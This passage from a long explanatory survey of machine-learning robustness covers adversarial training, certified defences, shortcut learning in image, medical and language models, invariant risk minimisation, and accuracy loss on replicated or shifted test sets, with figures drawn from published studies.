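On CIFAR-10 their network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. With ordinary training, the same design reached 95.2% on unaltered images. On MNIST, with a much larger limit of 0.3 of the brightness range, accuracy under attack was 89.3%. Training against PGD failed for very small networks, which gave every image the same label. Training on single-step attacks at the larger limits also failed, because the networks learned to recognise only that narrow set of altered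 images and had no defence against PGD.

The claim about CIFAR-10 has held up well. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% in 2018, and a stronger standard test now gives 44.0%, less than two points below the figure originally claimed. But Athalye and colleagues also noted that training against a per-pixel limit gives only limited protection when an attacker measures the size of a change differently.

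Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every training step includes an attack. With the ten-step attack now common on CIFAR-10, each step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss by comparing 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. The 98 trained for the 8/255 limit on CIFAR-10 were on average 12.0 points less accurate than the best ordinary network, but part of that gap reflects older or weaker designs. They were 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, which is a fairer estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

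### Randomised smoothing

Certified robustness is a proof that no change up to a given size can alter a network's answer on a particular image. Adversarial training offers no such proof, so a better attack might still succeed. Early methods of certification worked only for small networks or gave very weak guarantees. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, improved randomized smoothing, which works for a network of any size because it treats the network as a black box.

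The method makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and has the network classify them all. The answer is the most common label. If someone alters the original image slightly, the new set of noisy copies overlaps heavily with the old one, so the share of copies given each label can't change much.

Cohen and colleagues calculated exactly how much it can change. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. The answer stays the same for every change shorter than

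R = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

where the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of a bell curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. If all that is known about the runner-up is that p_B is at most 1 − p_A, the formula becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

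Suppose that σ is 0.5 and the label "dog" has a probability of at least 0.9. The certified radius is then 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. The proof uses the least favourable network that fits these facts, which has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Even for that network, a change of length 0.32 leaves "dog" with at least 74% of the vote, and a change of 0.64 reduces it to 50%. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

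A radius of 0.64 is small. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, it covers a change of about 3 levels in every value at once. The usual limit of 8/255 allows every value to change by 8 levels, which gives a length of about 1.74, so this certificate would not cover every attack within that limit.

The method has to estimate these probabilities by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% risk that a certificate was wrong. To certify a probability of at least 0.9 at that risk, the network has to answer "dog" for about 90,300 of the copies. Each certificate took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. With 100 copies, the method could predict a label without a certificate in 0.15 seconds, but it declined to answer for 12% of images.

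More noise allows larger certificates but makes the images harder to recognise, so Cohen and colleagues chose the best noise level for each radius on ImageNet:

| Certified radius | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and certified | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

No other certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet photographs at the time. The guarantee does not depend on the attacker's skill, so it can't fail the way defensive distillation did. But it applies only to changes of limited length, and even at the smallest radius in the table it covers just half the images.

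Other methods can certify small networks against per-pixel changes directly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, includes one such network with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The best attack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures. This certainty comes with a large loss of accuracy on unaltered images, of which the network classifies only 44.73% correctly.

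### The plateau on CIFAR-10

RobustBench tests most entries with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD and one attack that doesn't use gradients. Because these entries are all tested the same way, their results show how the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has changed.

The line starts at 44.0% with the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues. It reached 59.5% by the end of 2019, with the help of extra unlabelled images, and 65.9% in October 2020. It was 66.6% in 2021, with no gain in 2022, then 71.1% in 2023 and 73.7% in 2024. Robust accuracy thus rose by about 22 points in a little over three years, then by about 8 in the next four. The 2024 record still led the leaderboard in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists it first. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench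 is 42.7%.

In his 2024 talk, Carlini recalled being optimistic because the trend up to 2020 pointed to roughly 90% by 2024. He thought the researchers might have set themselves too hard a problem by assuming an attacker who knows everything about the network and can alter any pixel.

Bartoldson and colleagues, who set the 2024 record, tested whether larger networks and more data would be enough. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on as many as 100 million computer-generated images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss:

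loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the results, and B and E depend on image quality. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains.

The formula suggested that earlier teams had trained networks that were too large on too few images. Consistent with this, a network with 79 million parameters beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million, by about one percentage point using the same amount of computation. A larger network trained on more data reached 73.7%.

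It also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect images. Matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used for the record network. Extrapolating this far is very uncertain and assumes that training methods don't improve, but the estimate suggests that scale alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

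Bartoldson and colleagues estimated human performance from the 2,629 altered test images that fooled their network. Three members of the team labelled these images and got about 64% right on average, roughly 25 points lower than on the unaltered versions. If people got all the other images right, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

Many of the errors seem to have occurred because the attack had changed the images so much that their labels no longer applied. Using the three people's answers and GPT-4's, the team judged 727 of the images invalid for this reason. Some had become unrecognisable, while others convincingly showed something else. A change of 8/255 can do this to a picture only 32 pixels wide, particularly when the attack targets a robust network, which it can fool only by altering visible features.

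Nobody should expect a score of 100%, because some of the images are invalid. Excluding those images raises the network's score to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%, so the gap between the two stays at about 17 points. The human figure is not a robust accuracy in the usual sense, because the attack targeted the network. Images optimised against the three labellers would presumably have fooled them more often.

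### How far to trust the tests

A fixed test also misses some weaknesses, so *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites other researchers to submit adaptive attacks. MeanSparse, a method that adds an operation to an already trained network, appeared to raise the 2024 record under AutoAttack from 73.7% to 75.3%. When testers adapted the attack to the new operation, the figure fell to 73.1%, slightly below that of the original network. Another entry dropped from 71.3% to 64.2% when testers added images made to fool the network it was built from. In July 2026, Bunzel still called the MeanSparse network the most robust, based on the uncorrected 75.3%.

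The attack software can be faulty too. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks, giving each attack the same allowance of computation. They scored each attack by how close it came to the best result any attack had found, across a range of perturbation sizes. The improved version of PGD used in AutoAttack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. The difference came from small details, such as how often the attack restarts or which loss it uses. Someone using the weaker version would overestimate a network's robustness even if the defence did not mask gradients.

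AutoAttack remains the usual test for new defences, as in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), but researchers don't always run it in full. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* uses only a quarter of the test images and leaves out one of AutoAttack's four attacks, which makes its scores about half a point higher than those on the leaderboard.

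## Right answers for the wrong reasons

Networks fail on ordinary inputs as well as on adversarial examples, which an attacker designs to fool them. The cause is often a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training and test data but is not what the network was meant to learn. The shortcut in the tank story is a legend, but from 2017 onwards researchers documented real ones in photographs, X-rays and text.

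### Why training favours any cue that works

In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues imagine a network trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training photographs stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the network relies on the background and fails to recognize a cow on a sandy beach.

An example with invented numbers shows how this follows from minimising the average loss. Suppose there are 500 cows and 500 camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A rule that uses only the background gets 950 of the 1,000 pictures right. Suppose the network can also use the animal's shape, but shape alone gives the right answer only 90% of the time, and the two cues' errors are independent. Sand then multiplies the odds of "camel" by 0.95/0.05 = 19, while a cow's shape multiplies the odds of "cow" by 0.9/0.1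 = 9. For a cow on a beach, the odds are therefore 19 to 9 in favour of "camel", a probability of 68%. Combining the two cues this way gives the lowest average loss they allow.

This classifier labels an image by its background whenever the cues conflict. It scores 95% on a random test set from the same source, 50% when the backgrounds are random, and 5% when they are all swapped.

A network could avoid the mistake by learning to recognise shapes better, but it gains little by doing so. Learning the background alone cuts the average loss from 0.69 to 0.20. The 50 exceptions account for three quarters of the remaining loss, and a large network can memorise them.

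In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a simple network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than chance when the shapes moved. It had no way to infer from the training data that shape, rather than position, was the intended cue. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have used this shortcut.

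### Texture and shape

Many researchers believed that image networks recognise objects by their shape, as people do. A 2016 study concluded that such networks "implicitly learn representations of shape that reflect human shape perception". *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this with pictures in which shape and texture indicated different objects.

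The experiment started with 160 photographs of objects from 16 categories, each on a white background, and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or rows of bottles. All four networks tested classified every one of these correctly. An algorithm called style transfer then repainted the objects with the textures to produce 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and picked one of the 16 categories, with instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture.

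When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard network, and ranged from 17.2% to 42.9% for the other three networks. These percentages exclude answers that matched neither cue, which were common because many of the images were hard to recognise.

ImageNet partly explains the result. A network that used only patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to show most objects' shapes, still had the right label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues therefore repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The small-patch network reached only 10.0% on this version. ResNet-50, trained on the repainted images, classified images by shape 81% of the time in the cue-conflict test, so its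 design had not prevented it from learning shape. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, but training on both kinds of image and finishing with ordinary ones raised it to 76.7%.

Later work casts some doubt on the cue-conflict test. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the misleading texture from the background of the images but left the objects' shapes intact. The networks' shape scores rose, though a pure measure of shape recognition should have barely changed. Training on repainted images raised the scores by about as much, so part of the jump from 22% to 81% may come from ignoring texture rather than recognizing shapes better.

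The choice of test also matters for large vision models. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) examined OpenCLIP models, which learn from images and their captions. The original images showed no clear preference for shape in these models, but a revised benchmark consistently did. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), using its own cue-conflict images, found that standard image encoders still mostly follow texture, but that adding language guidance during training shifted them markedly towards shape. The texture bias found in 2018 thus seems to depend more on what a network learns from than on its being a neural network.

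### A horse, an aeroplane and a hospital

Researchers often call a model that relies on a shortcut a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand human language. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer without seeing a face.

The best-known case in machine learning also involves horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used a method that divides a classifier's score among an image's pixels to show which parts of the image contributed to its answer. To identify horses, one classifier relied on a tag naming the picture's source, which appeared in the bottom left corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset. Removing the tag stopped the classifier from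 recognising the horse, and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari made the classifier label the car a horse. Researchers had used the dataset of 9,963 images since 2007 without noticing the tags.

That classifier was an older kind of model, not a neural network. A neural network trained on the same pictures relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected it. But it used a different shortcut to recognise aeroplanes. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the edges, and the padding on aeroplane pictures was usually plain blue, like the sky. The network had learned to use this padding as a sign of an aeroplane. People who inspected its results one by one had missed the problem, which emerged only when a program grouped thousands of explanations of its decisions by similarity.

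Hospitals offer many more such cues. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a random patient with pneumonia higher than a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

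A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals. But 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. When tested on each hospital separately, so that the hospital gave no clue to the diagnosis, the network had an AUC of only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Its AUC was 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, though that figure is uncertain because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia.

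A separate network could name the hospital for over 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right. Cropping out the token would not have hidden the hospital, because on average 36 of 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% confidence.

To test whether networks exploit such clues, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was split between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 5%, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, so the hospital helped predict the disease, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

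COVID-19 datasets had an extreme version of this imbalance. Many research groups took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another. In 2021, *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* pointed out that most published studies had taken negative images from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five, so a network could succeed by telling adults from children.

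DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way as these studies, and the networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Swapping the left and right markers between a positive and a negative image changed the predicted odds of COVID-19, as did moving the patient's collarbones to the top edge of the picture.

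DeGrave and colleagues expected fewer shortcuts in a second dataset, whose images all came from one region of Spain, but networks trained on it also did poorly elsewhere. They warn that even a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut. For example, networks can detect a patient's sex from an X-ray, and if infection rates differ between men and women in the same way at the original and new hospitals, sex will work as a cue at both.

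Careful data collection helps. In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a popular dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The test covered only certain kinds of shortcut. In 2025, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* still named shortcut learning as a major reason a review one year into the pandemic had found no clinically viable models.

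### Sentences that share words

Language networks had similar problems. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added one irrelevant sentence to the end of Wikipedia paragraphs that systems had to answer questions about. One paragraph included the fact that John Elway played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and a leading system had to name the quarterback who was 38 in that game. It changed its answer from Elway to Jeff Dean after they added a sentence saying that Dean wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV".

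A program produced these sentences by changing names and numbers in the question and adding a false answer, and paid workers corrected the grammar. The average score of 16 published systems, measured by word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. People's scores fell from 92.6% to 79.5%, partly because the test counted the worst result from up to five added sentences, which also captures ordinary mistakes. With one sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2%. Jia and Liang noted that the reading systems failed to react to changes of a word or two that completely alter a sentence's meaning, the reverse of the weakness in image networks, which react to changes that don't matter.

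In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that networks answer yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second, and then tested for this shortcut. It gives the right answer for "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and "The actor advised the lawyer", but the wrong answer for "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors".

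In MNLI, the standard training set, 2,158 examples fit the rule and only 261 contradict it. A network may learn little about grammar even from those 261, because 133 of them have a negation only in the first sentence, and the network can handle those 133 with another crude rule about the word "not".

The HANS test contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. It covers the word-overlap rule and two narrower versions of it, and each rule gives the wrong answer for half of its pairs. Four networks that did well on MNLI were nearly always right when the rule worked. When the rule failed, they mostly scored below 10%, while guessing would score 50%. One of them, BERT, was then among the strongest language models. It scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, although other research had shown that it can distinguish the two. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data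 reduced the errors, so they probably resulted more from the training data than from the network's limited capacity.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* found the failure its researchers expected, whereas Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, began with a success they doubted. In the task they used, a system reads a claim and a reason, then chooses which of two assumptions connects them. If the claim is that you should take an umbrella and the reason is that it's raining, the right assumption is that getting wet is bad, not that it is good. Only one system in an earlier contest had scored above 60%. BERT's best run reached 77%, three points below people with no training in the task. Niven and Kao wrote that they were "surprised", since nobody had given BERT the world knowledge that the task seems to require.

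They looked at the questions BERT found easy and found that the word "not" hinted at the answer. In 64% of all the questions, only one of the two assumptions contained "not", and that assumption was correct 61% of the time. They then trained BERT on the assumptions alone. The task is meaningless without the claim and the reason, but BERT still reached 71%. They next added a copy of every question with the claim negated, which made the other assumption correct, so each cue word appeared equally often in correct and incorrect answers. BERT's best score dropped to 53%, and they concluded that it had "learned nothing about argument comprehension".

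Researchers now run similar tests on large language models. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) built six sets of questions, each around a different shortcut, and took three of them from HANS. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted all the nouns from inference questions and measured how much of each model's performance above chance remained. The table also includes RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT.

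| Model | Share kept on MNLI | Share kept on ANLI, a set written to fool models |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 72% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |

The larger models' accuracy on MNLI drops more when the nouns are removed, which suggests that they use more of the sentence's content. But GPT-4o keeps over half of its advantage over chance even without any nouns. It may be using shortcuts or have memorised the questions, though the remaining words sometimes carry enough meaning to infer the answer.

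### One name for many failures

By 2020 researchers had found models getting right answers for the wrong reasons in vision, language, medicine and games. In a synthesis published that year, Geirhos and colleagues argued that these failures were symptoms of a single problem, which they called shortcut learning. They defined a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data but fails on systematically different data. They also attributed adversarial examples partly to shortcuts, because a rule that relies on faint, non-robust features fits this definition.

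Geirhos and colleagues drew on an old lesson from animal psychology. Rats once seemed to find their way through a maze by small differences in colour, which they can hardly see, but they were actually smelling the paint. The researchers adapted a rule from psychology for machine learning, that one should never credit a system with a high-level ability if a shortcut is enough to explain its result. They wanted it to be standard practice to test models on data that differs systematically from the training data, using tests that have a clear right answer and that most current models do poorly on.

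This definition is difficult because it depends on what someone intended. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". A metal token plainly has nothing to do with pneumonia, but skin texture is a real feature of elephants, so a network that relies on texture differs from people without necessarily being wrong about the task.

### Invariant risk minimisation

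Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a way to remove shortcuts without first identifying them. Researchers usually shuffle data from different sources together, which destroys evidence of which cues hold everywhere. Suppose the background matches the animal, such as grass behind a cow, in 80% of photographs from one country and 90% from another. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries but varies between them, which suggests that grass is not part of what makes an animal a cow.

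Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) keeps the sources apart as separate environments and trains the network to use only cues whose relation to the label stays the same:

minimise over Φ and w: sum over environments e of R_e(w ∘ Φ)

subject to: w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every environment

Here Φ turns an image into features, w turns the features into an answer, and R_e is the average loss in environment e. If Φ passes on only the background, the best w gives "cow" a probability of 80% for grass in one country and 90% in the other. No single w is best in both, so the condition rules this Φ out. A Φ that passes on only the animal's shape meets the condition if shape is equally reliable in both countries.

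Because the condition is hard to enforce exactly, the practical version replaces it with a penalty:

minimise over Φ: sum over e of [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Φ is now the whole network, w is a single number that multiplies its output, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A network trained on equal amounts of data from both countries would assign "cow" a probability of 85% when the background is grass. This is too confident for one country, where a w of about 0.80 would lower the loss. It is not confident enough for the other, where the best w is about 1.27. The slope of the loss at w = 1 is therefore not zero in either country, and the network is penalized for using the background.

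Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM by training networks to tell coloured digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a model that identified every digit correctly would score 75%. The colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. Plain training, which minimises the average loss over all the training data, scored 17.1% on the test images. IRM scored 66.9%, not far below the 73.0% of a network trained on greyscale digits.

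Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers behind IRM, then compared it with other methods in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods, including IRM and plain training, on seven image datasets. They were strict about how to choose settings such as λ, because choosing them by looking at the test environment uses information that the method is supposed to do without. The table gives average accuracy on environments left out of training.

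| Data used to choose the settings | Coloured digits: plain | Coloured digits: IRM | All seven datasets: plain | All seven datasets: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments, pooled | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| One training environment held out at a time | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| The test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

IRM had a large advantage on coloured digits only when the settings were chosen using the test environment. However the settings were chosen, none of the other eight methods beat plain training by more than one percentage point on average over the seven datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave plain training a larger network than most earlier studies had used, and varied the training images with random crops and colour changes. With these standard techniques, plain training beat the best published results of specialised methods on four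 datasets. Two years later, *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reported a similar pattern on five of the datasets, with 63.3% for plain training and 61.6% for IRM.

These results do not show that shortcuts are harmless. In every dataset except the coloured digits, the environments differ mainly in how the pictures look, for example photographs and cartoons, and probably not in how an image relates to its label. Plain training is hard to beat on these datasets partly because they contain no shortcut whose relationship to the label reverses between environments. But theory also gives a reason to doubt IRM. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that, in a simplified model, a classifier can almost satisfy the penalty IRM uses in practice and ignore the shortcut on nearly all the training data, yet behave like a plainly trained classifier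 in a test environment far from the training ones.

Methods for removing shortcuts from language models have made some progress on HANS. *UNMASK* (2026) compared several of them on BERT. On pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer, BERT scored 9.5% with ordinary training and 55.5% with the best of these methods, though the results varied widely between runs. On the two narrower rules, the same method raised the scores from 1.4% to 19.3% and from 5.3% to 34.7%, both well below the 50% expected from guessing.

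## Loss of accuracy on new data

Networks that rely on shortcuts fail when new data differ from the training data in a specific way, such as the marker a hospital puts on its X-rays. Image networks also lose accuracy on new photographs chosen to match the old ones as closely as possible. Researchers discovered this while looking for a different problem, overfitting to the test set. By 2018 they had spent almost ten years choosing networks by their scores on the same test images, despite advice to keep test data aside until the final evaluation. They expected the chosen networks to suit those particular images and do worse on any others.

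### Repeating the original recipe

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) found that a wide range of networks lost 4 to 10 percentage points of accuracy on new images. The same researchers extended the work to ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).

For CIFAR-10, the researchers returned to Tiny Images, the larger collection that the original pictures came from, and matched the original mix of search keywords. Two of them labelled the new images, following the same instructions as the students who had labelled the originals. The resulting test set had 2,000 images.

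For ImageNet, the researchers searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw 48 candidates at a time and picked those that showed a given object. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who picked it is called its selection frequency. The researchers mixed in some original ImageNet pictures to measure their selection frequencies too. They then chose ten new pictures for each of the 1,000 classes so that the frequencies matched those of the originals, and removed wrongly labelled pictures by hand.

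Every network did worse on the new images. The table counts only a network's first answer.

| Network | Dataset | Original test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | ImageNet | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet, the best on the original test | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| An early convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |
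| The best network | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |

Chance could explain only about one point of the drop on ImageNet. Overfitting to the test set doesn't fit the pattern either. The latest networks came out of the longest period of tuning on the old images, so they should have lost the most. They lost the least, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. On ImageNet the results lie close to a straight line:

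new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

According to this line, when a network's accuracy on the original test rises from 60% to 80%, its accuracy on the new one rises from 46.4% to 68.6%. The gain is 22.2 points on the new test, compared with 20 on the original, so the progress of those years was real. Recht and colleagues could not exclude a kind of overfitting that lowers every network's accuracy by the same amount.

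They suspected instead that their images were slightly harder. To test this, they made two more ImageNet test sets from the same candidates. One contained the ten pictures per class that workers had selected most often, and average accuracy on it was 2.1 points higher than on the original test. The other contained pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, and accuracy on it was 3.2 points lower than on the original. On the matched set, it was 11.8 points lower. All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same website, but average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the highest and the lowest.

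### A bias in the replication

Some of the MIT researchers who had explained adversarial examples as features found a flaw in the matching. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the flaw with coins. Suppose one pile contains rigged coins that always land heads, and another contains fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads every time, about one in 1,000. These coins now have the same record as the rigged ones, but they are still fair.

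Selection frequencies based on about ten workers are noisy. Most Flickr candidates are poorer examples of their class than ImageNet's pictures, which had already passed a selection. If a candidate and an original both score 75%, the candidate's score is probably too high and the original's too low. Matching candidates to originals by score therefore lets in pictures that are harder than the originals.

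Engstrom and colleagues at MIT showed each picture to 40 new workers, who selected the original pictures 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7% of the time. In the first study, the new pictures had scored slightly higher than the originals. After correcting for the remaining noise, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy were unexplained, give or take 1.5 points.

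This confirms that the new images were harder and explains why. But they do not seem to be much harder for people. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on both ImageNet test sets. The replication exaggerated how much accuracy networks lose on equivalent data, but it also exposed a kind of difficulty that affects networks more than people.

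### Noise, blur and snow

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied the same changes to every ImageNet test image and measured the average result, whereas an attacker looks for the worst change to each image. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, has 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, motion blur, snow, fog and pixelation, each at five levels of severity. Networks tested on it must not be trained on these corruptions.

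Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark compares each network with AlexNet:

corruption error = network's errors over the five levels ÷ AlexNet's errors over the five levels

ResNet-50's average score over the 15 corruptions was 76.7%, better than AlexNet's 100%, but it also makes fewer errors on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore calculated a second score that subtracts each network's clean error rate before comparing them. Suppose, for illustration, that a corruption raises AlexNet's error rate to 80% and ResNet-50's to 62.2%. AlexNet has lost 36.5 points and ResNet-50 has lost 38.3, so ResNet-50 scores 78% on the first measure but 105% on the second. Its actual average on the second measure was also 105%. Several years of better designs had reduced errors overall but had not made networks any better at coping with corruption. Hendrycks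 and Dietterich concluded that classifiers described as "superhuman" were clearly worse than humans.

They also tested sequences in which an image changes very slightly from one frame to the next. When the object gradually changed size, a smaller network, ResNet-18, switched its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

Corruption turned out to be one of the easier problems to make progress on. A larger network, ResNeXt-101, reached 62.2% on the first measure and 80.1% on the second. Geirhos and colleagues had trained networks on repainted images as well as ordinary ones to counter texture bias, and the same method cut ResNet-50's corruption error from 76.7% to 69.3%. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021) reports a reduction of more than 23 points from combining two ways of varying the training images, one of which uses other neural networks to distort them.

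### Household objects in unusual positions

People usually photograph a chair upright, from the front and in a suitable room. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) designed *ObjectNet* as a test in which networks could not rely on such habits. They paid 5,982 people to photograph objects at home. An app randomly chose one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, and displayed a box on the phone's screen to show how to position the object. The researchers checked all 95,824 pictures and kept 50,000. These cover 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

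On those 113 classes, six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. The newer networks did better on both tests, but the gap stayed about the same. In a preliminary test, seven people were asked which objects were present, and they were right about 95% of the time.

Accuracy on ObjectNet varied by about 15 percentage points between the easiest and hardest rooms, 20 points between the easiest and hardest rotations, and 15 points between the easiest and hardest camera angles. When the researchers counted only the easier conditions, accuracy mostly returned to its usual level. Extra training helped less on ObjectNet than on eleven other datasets, where eight training images per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points. On ObjectNet, eight images per class raised ResNet-152's accuracy from 29% to 39%, and 64 images per class raised it only to 50%.

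Part of the difficulty comes from what surrounds the object. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) reports that networks recognised 26.9% of ObjectNet's bananas in full pictures and 70.3% in pictures cropped to the banana. Cropping narrowed the overall accuracy gap between ObjectNet and ImageNet but did not close it.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

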